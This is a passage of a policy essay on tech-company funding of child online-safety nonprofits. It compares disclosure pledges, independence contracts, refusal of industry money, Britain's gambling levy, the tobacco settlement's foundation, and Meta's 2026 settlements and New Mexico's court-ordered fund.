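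The study of nonprofits' texts would be cheap by comparison, but it requires knowing when each group first received funding. For many groups that technology companies fund, only the company and the group have that date.

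## Disclosure, levies and settlements as alternatives to voluntary gifts

The mildest remedy is for a nonprofit to publish the date and size of every company gift, which it could do in an afternoon. It could also protect its independence by contract or decline the gift. Another option is to replace gifts with money that the company has to pay and can't direct.

### The disclosure pledge

A coalition of mental health, youth and online safety organisations has launched a pledge that calls on American nonprofits to disclose any funding from, or partnerships with, large technology companies. Issue One, a member of the coalition, says that only disclosure lets the public judge these groups' messages accurately.

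The Stop Child Predators Coalition, the sister organisation of the charity that gets almost all of its money from Meta, shows what the pledge could add to tax returns. In 2023 it raised $210,000, all from the trade association NetChoice. In 2024 it raised $95,000, and Issue One could not identify the donors. Their names would be public if the group had signed and kept such a pledge. But a group with these finances has the strongest reason not to sign, so a voluntary pledge will mostly attract groups with little to hide.

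Disclosure can change what people do. Two members of the California coalition on children and AI resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, but they were professionals who knew what the company's involvement implied. A parent who reads that Meta sponsors the National PTA may not know how far to discount the PTA's praise for Instagram.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who secretly earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the advisers suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. The guessers did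 discount the advice, but not by enough.

Disclosure probably works better for the PTA than it did in the coin experiment, because a parent association has a reputation to protect, while an adviser in a laboratory never meets the guesser again. The experiment is still a good reason to disclose more than a sponsor's name. TikTok's contracts required the PTA to supply "positive quotes" about the sponsorship. Parents would have learned much more from that requirement than from a logo on the PTA's website.

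### Contracts that protect independence

OpenAI's $2 million gift of November 2026 comes with published promises about who controls the results. The money goes to the research network of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, which launched in Geneva in July. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists governments, UN agencies, technology companies, educators and child welfare experts as participants. OpenAI also signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum that includes a research programme and safeguards for the programme's independence. According to OpenAI, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish even negative or inconclusive findings.

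If the tobacco companies' contract with their evaluators of Life Skills Training had included a publication rule like this, schools in West Virginia could have seen that pupils' smoking had increased and asked how smoking had changed in the control group.

OpenAI's promise covers researchers' conclusions more clearly than their choice of questions. Its contribution pays for useful tools to measure the risks and opportunities of AI for children. But a team could control every word of its findings and still never study whether a particular feature of ChatGPT makes children dependent on it, because nobody had funded that project. The teams may also need data that only the companies hold. A better contract would let researchers choose the products and features they test, and require the company to hand over the data by a fixed date.

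In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), published in June, OpenAI wrote that responsibility for children's safe access to AI "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves", and accepted that companies should build in safeguards by default. This is close to what critics of industry funding want to hear. Researchers could test these statements by measuring the safeguards independently, which would be more useful than another statement of support.

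An independence clause like PROJECT ROCKIT's can't oblige a funder to renew a grant. A company could reduce a nonprofit's worry about renewal by paying several years' funding upfront, with no right to reclaim it.

A long funding commitment is not enough if the company can end it early. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose founding documents promised independence. The company and the foundation ended the agreement in 2023, about halfway through, with a final payment.

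### Refusing the money

The World Health Organization (WHO) told governments from the start not to work with that foundation, whatever its founding documents promised. It relied on Article 5.3 of its tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their public health policies from the commercial interests of the tobacco industry. The treaty has been in force since 2005 and has more than 180 parties.

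Under the more specific guidelines to Article 5.3, which the parties adopted in 2008, governments should reject partnerships with tobacco companies and should not accept or endorse the industry's youth programmes or public education. They should deal with the companies only as far as regulation requires, and do so openly.

Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty advise governments to refuse voluntary contributions from tobacco companies. If West Virginia had followed this advice, it would have had to turn down the $4.5 million that two tobacco companies gave it for Life Skills Training. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so no American state has had to follow the guidelines. Even in countries that ratified it, the guidelines are recommendations, and a government that ignores them faces little more than criticism.

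The treaty also binds governments rather than charities. A similar rule for technology would keep Google's lessons out of state schools, as Ireland has done with industry-funded alcohol lessons, but the National PTA could still take Google's money.

The case for refusing all technology money is weaker than the case for refusing all tobacco money. The guidelines start from the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable, since no cigarette is safe. A developer can make a chatbot considerably safer for a 13-year-old, and regulators need its engineers to explain how. But governments could still distinguish, as the treaty does, between talking to an industry and taking its money. The PTA said it accepted Meta's sponsorship to get a "seat at the table". If legislators and companies routinely consulted parents' groups, those groups would not need to accept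 sponsorship to be heard.

A group that refuses company money can still depend on companies. In February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a new scheme to rate how well platforms protect teenagers, which its organisers compared to safety ratings for new cars. They developed it without money from the technology industry, and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, welcomed it. But the scheme relies on companies to volunteer and to submit the internal policies and designs that outside experts will judge. A platform that expects a bad rating can stay out, whereas a carmaker can't opt out of a government crash test.

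### Britain's gambling levy

A nonprofit that refuses industry gifts is left with a gap in its budget, which a levy can fill. The law requires an industry to pay the levy, and a public body spends the money. Britain introduced a gambling levy in April 2025, after relying on donations for about twenty years.

The Gambling Act of 2005 gave British ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies. Before they used it, licence rules told companies to donate to research, prevention and treatment but set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and research and ran public campaigns. By the end of the voluntary system, GambleAware was receiving about £50 million a year.

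GambleAware faced the same complaint as the online safety groups. Campaigners told the Charity Commission that the charity's material focused on gamblers' self-control and neglected the harm that gambling products are designed to do. The Commission did not uphold the complaint, and GambleAware itself called for tighter restrictions on gambling advertising. Donations therefore did not keep the charity silent about the industry's conduct, but its income still depended on companies that such restrictions would hurt.

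The levy is a percentage of what a company keeps from customers' stakes after paying out winnings. Online operators pay 1.1 per cent, betting shops and casinos 0.5 per cent, and some smaller parts of the industry as little as 0.1 per cent. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, and the first collection raised nearly £120 million. Half goes to the health service for treatment, 30 per cent to prevention, and 20 per cent to the national research funding agency. A government health office leads the prevention work in England.

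GambleAware announced in July 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026 because the state was taking over its work. Charities that had relied on its grants complained that they did not know who would pay for their services afterwards. The objection that small charities may close is therefore serious, since a helpline with three months' reserves can fail before a public body is ready to take applications. The government can largely avoid such closures by guaranteeing existing grants for a year or two while it sets up the replacement.

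A similar levy on alcohol would affect Drinkaware more than any other British charity. Its trustees would no longer have to worry about losing donations if the industry disliked how they spent the money. But the government might decide to do the charity's work itself, as it did with GambleAware's.

A technology levy could be a tiny share of company revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Education Week (2026). A levy of 0.01 per cent on that would raise about $20 million, nearly eight times the income of the Family Online Safety Institute in 2024. A levy would also stop companies from leaving the cost to their rivals, as a gambling company could when it gave only £1.

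Under a levy, companies would still try to influence how much they paid and what the money bought. A government can lower the rate, and companies that have stopped lobbying charities can lobby ministers harder. They can also argue that "prevention" means posters advising gamblers to set a limit. The British levy still allows companies to make gifts to groups they like, but it removes their power to cut off a particular charity that has annoyed them.

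### The foundation that the tobacco settlement created

Lawsuits can also force companies to pay. The 1998 settlement between American states and the tobacco companies required the companies to close the Tobacco Institute and fund the American Legacy Foundation (now Truth Initiative), a new national foundation to reduce youth smoking.

The companies had no seats on its board. Associations of state attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of the eleven directors from their own members. Those six chose the other five, who had to have expertise in fields such as public health, medicine and child psychology.

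The companies did win limits on what the foundation could say. The foundation could not lobby, and it could use its main advertising fund only to explain the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco. It could not use that fund for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. Lorillard accused the foundation of breaking this rule with its "truth" advertisements, including one in which a caller offered to sell the company dog urine, a source of one of the chemicals in cigarettes. After more than four years of litigation, Delaware's highest court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

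Despite the clause, the foundation ran a campaign that attacked the industry's marketing, and studies linked the campaign to less smoking among young people. But a smaller organisation could not have afforded four years of litigation, and might have dropped the advertisements after the first lawyer's letter. Similar settlements would be better without such a clause.

The foundation's funding was less secure than its independence. It received about $1.45 billion for public education over the first five years. After 2003, the companies had to keep paying only if the settlement's participants together held at least 99.05 per cent of the cigarette market. Small manufacturers outside the settlement had already taken more than the remaining 0.95 per cent, so the payments stopped. The foundation has since relied mainly on investments it built up from the early payments.

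The states received far more money than the foundation and did not have to spend any of it on tobacco control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that from 2000 to 2005 they allocated about 30 per cent to health care, 23 per cent to covering budget shortfalls and 3.5 per cent to tobacco control. Many states also sold bonds against future payments, which gave them cash immediately but reduced what they would receive later.

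Florida, which had settled separately in 1997, spent heavily on its own prominent "truth" campaign from 1998, but by 2003 the legislature had cut the budget to almost nothing. In 2006 voters restored the funding by amending the state constitution to reserve a fixed amount for prevention every year, based on 15 per cent of one year's settlement payments. Because legislators can't remove this earmark by themselves, it is probably the best protection against diversion that any state has found.

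### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. It denied the allegations. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so reports that include Texas give a total of $18 billion and those that leave it out give $17.1 billion.

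Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the trial, approved the deal the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first pressed the lawyers on its details. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that the four states in the trial had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties.

Part of the settlement money and the strictest limits depend on Meta's rivals. The table combines figures from *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (Washington Examiner) and *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A parent can lift both limits on use.

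| Term | Guaranteed | If rivals accept equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the states over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| California's share | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the condition is that TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on substantially the same duties and make comparable payments. The duties could come from their own settlements, verified voluntary compliance, or state or federal law. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that the whole industry must act because teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another". That is a fair point, and it also serves Meta's interest in not being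 the only platform with a midnight cutoff.

The condition has the same weakness as the tobacco foundation's market-share rule. A new app could undo it by gaining at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months, so the states would be unwise to plan programmes around the extra $5 billion.

The guaranteed sum is large for the states but fairly small for Meta, at about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue. Britain's online gambling companies pay a levy of nearly twice that share of their takings. The levy requires no finding or accusation against any individual company, and it has no ten-year limit.

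### How the states can spend Meta's money

Bansal and Hendrix report that the permitted uses include after-school and summer programmes, youth mental health and "digital wellness". In California the money is for preventing or repairing social media-related harm to young people, though the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. New Hampshire's share is up to $224 million, in ten equal instalments, according to the City of Rochester's *State of NH Announces Largest Social Media Settlement in History*.

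These purposes are narrower than those of the 1998 settlement, which should make diversion harder. But a state could use Meta's money to pay for an existing after-school programme and spend the tax money it saves on something else, and an audit of Meta would not detect this. Fund IRL, a coalition campaigning for the money to go to youth programmes and mental health services, has published spending principles that include transparency and evidence. Some of its supporters would presumably benefit from such spending, but they also have good reason to watch where the money goes.

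Even a settlement spent mostly on other things could transform a field as small as online safety education. If the states gave the field only 3.5 per cent of the guaranteed money, the share that once went to tobacco control, it would get about $42 million a year. Google's American fund for digital well-being, one of the largest voluntary funds, totals a little over $50 million. The National PTA, which spends more on digital wellness than on any other programme, could apply to the states for money and give up its remaining technology sponsors.

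Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* also reports that a research foundation will study teenagers' well-being online. It does not report who will choose the board, how much money the foundation will have or whether Meta must give it data, and these details matter more than the foundation's existence. If public officials choose the directors and give independent experts some of the seats, as they did after the 1998 settlement, the foundation could study the app features that companies rarely let outsiders examine. If Meta can veto board members or withhold data, the foundation could amount to a larger version of the research grants Meta already makes.

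### What the settlement requires of Meta

Groups that Meta funds have mostly advised families to set limits, whereas the settlement requires Meta to set some by default. Meta must also hide the number of likes from under-18s, silence notifications during school hours, ban cosmetic surgery filters and offer teenagers a feed without a personalised algorithm. According to California's summary, the settlement also includes an injunction against false or misleading statements about safety features. Such an order would make parents' guides that rely on Meta's descriptions, such as ConnectSafely's guide to Meta's chatbot, somewhat more reliable.

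Critics think the settlement still leaves too much to families. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said "we shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids". Fairplay complained that recommendation algorithms stay on by default, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. The settlement also allows infinite scroll. The criticism is right about those features but less fair to the time limits, because a default applies to every teenager whose parents do nothing, which no parents' guide can achieve.

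An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding.

The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. Gioino reports that the audits last five years, while News From The States reports that most of the safety features must last ten. For the second five years, outsiders would again rely largely on what Meta chose to tell them. Nonprofits that advise parents could press for a public summary rather than full publication, which California legislators also failed to get for chatbot audits.

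None of the terms in California's announcement restricts Meta's gifts to nonprofits. Meta can keep sponsoring groups that tell parents how to use the new controls, and it can now cite a court order as evidence that the controls are real.

### New Mexico's fund

New Mexico took its case against Meta to trial instead of settling. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers pollution, and ordered it to pay another $567 million for a fund to reduce the harm to young people.

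The fund alone is worth about $270 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents, well above the $38 to $53 per resident from California's share of the national settlement. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune that his state had also won protections that the settlement lacks, including a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He had an obvious interest in making the comparison.

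A trial is also riskier than a settlement. A jury could have found for Meta, and a company can appeal a judgment but normally not a settlement it has signed. In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the court's order, a threat it could hardly have made to 47 states at once.

The legal purpose of a nuisance fund is to reduce the harm the court found, which should make it harder for legislators to spend the money on roads. But that purpose leaves open what kind of programme would reduce the harm. The fund could pay for counselling, lessons on screen time or research into Instagram's recommendations, and only the research would help anyone write a better rule for developers.

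### Whether public money would pay for different lessons

Replacing companies' voluntary gifts with levies or settlements does not ensure that lessons for children will cover companies' obligations. Government-made lessons in Australia and Ireland also focus on pupils' conduct. A "digital wellness" grant from a state would probably fund more lessons of this kind.

Public officials can also have reasons to avoid the subject. A state that hopes to attract a data centre may not want its schools to criticise the company building it. Attorneys general who have just announced a major settlement may prefer lessons to cover the new controls rather than what they failed to win.

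The tobacco foundation is the best evidence that publicly controlled money can pay for a different message. Its board included serving politicians, yet the foundation told teenagers how the industry had marketed cigarettes to them. It probably helped that the settlement gave the foundation one clear subject, that public health experts sat on the board, and that the companies could not withdraw money they had already paid. It probably also helped that the lawsuits had forced the companies to release internal documents, which the foundation used in its advertisements.

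Social media now meets the last condition, because the cases against Meta and TikTok have produced thousands of pages of exhibits. A state that funds digital wellness lessons with Meta's money could require each curriculum to include a unit on these exhibits, in which pupils read what designers wrote about teenagers' attention and discuss which features a law should restrict. The state could also award the grants through a panel with no company representatives and pay for a randomised trial of the lessons. A company would be unlikely to sponsor that unit, but Meta's payments could legally cover it if the state treated it as a way to prevent harm.
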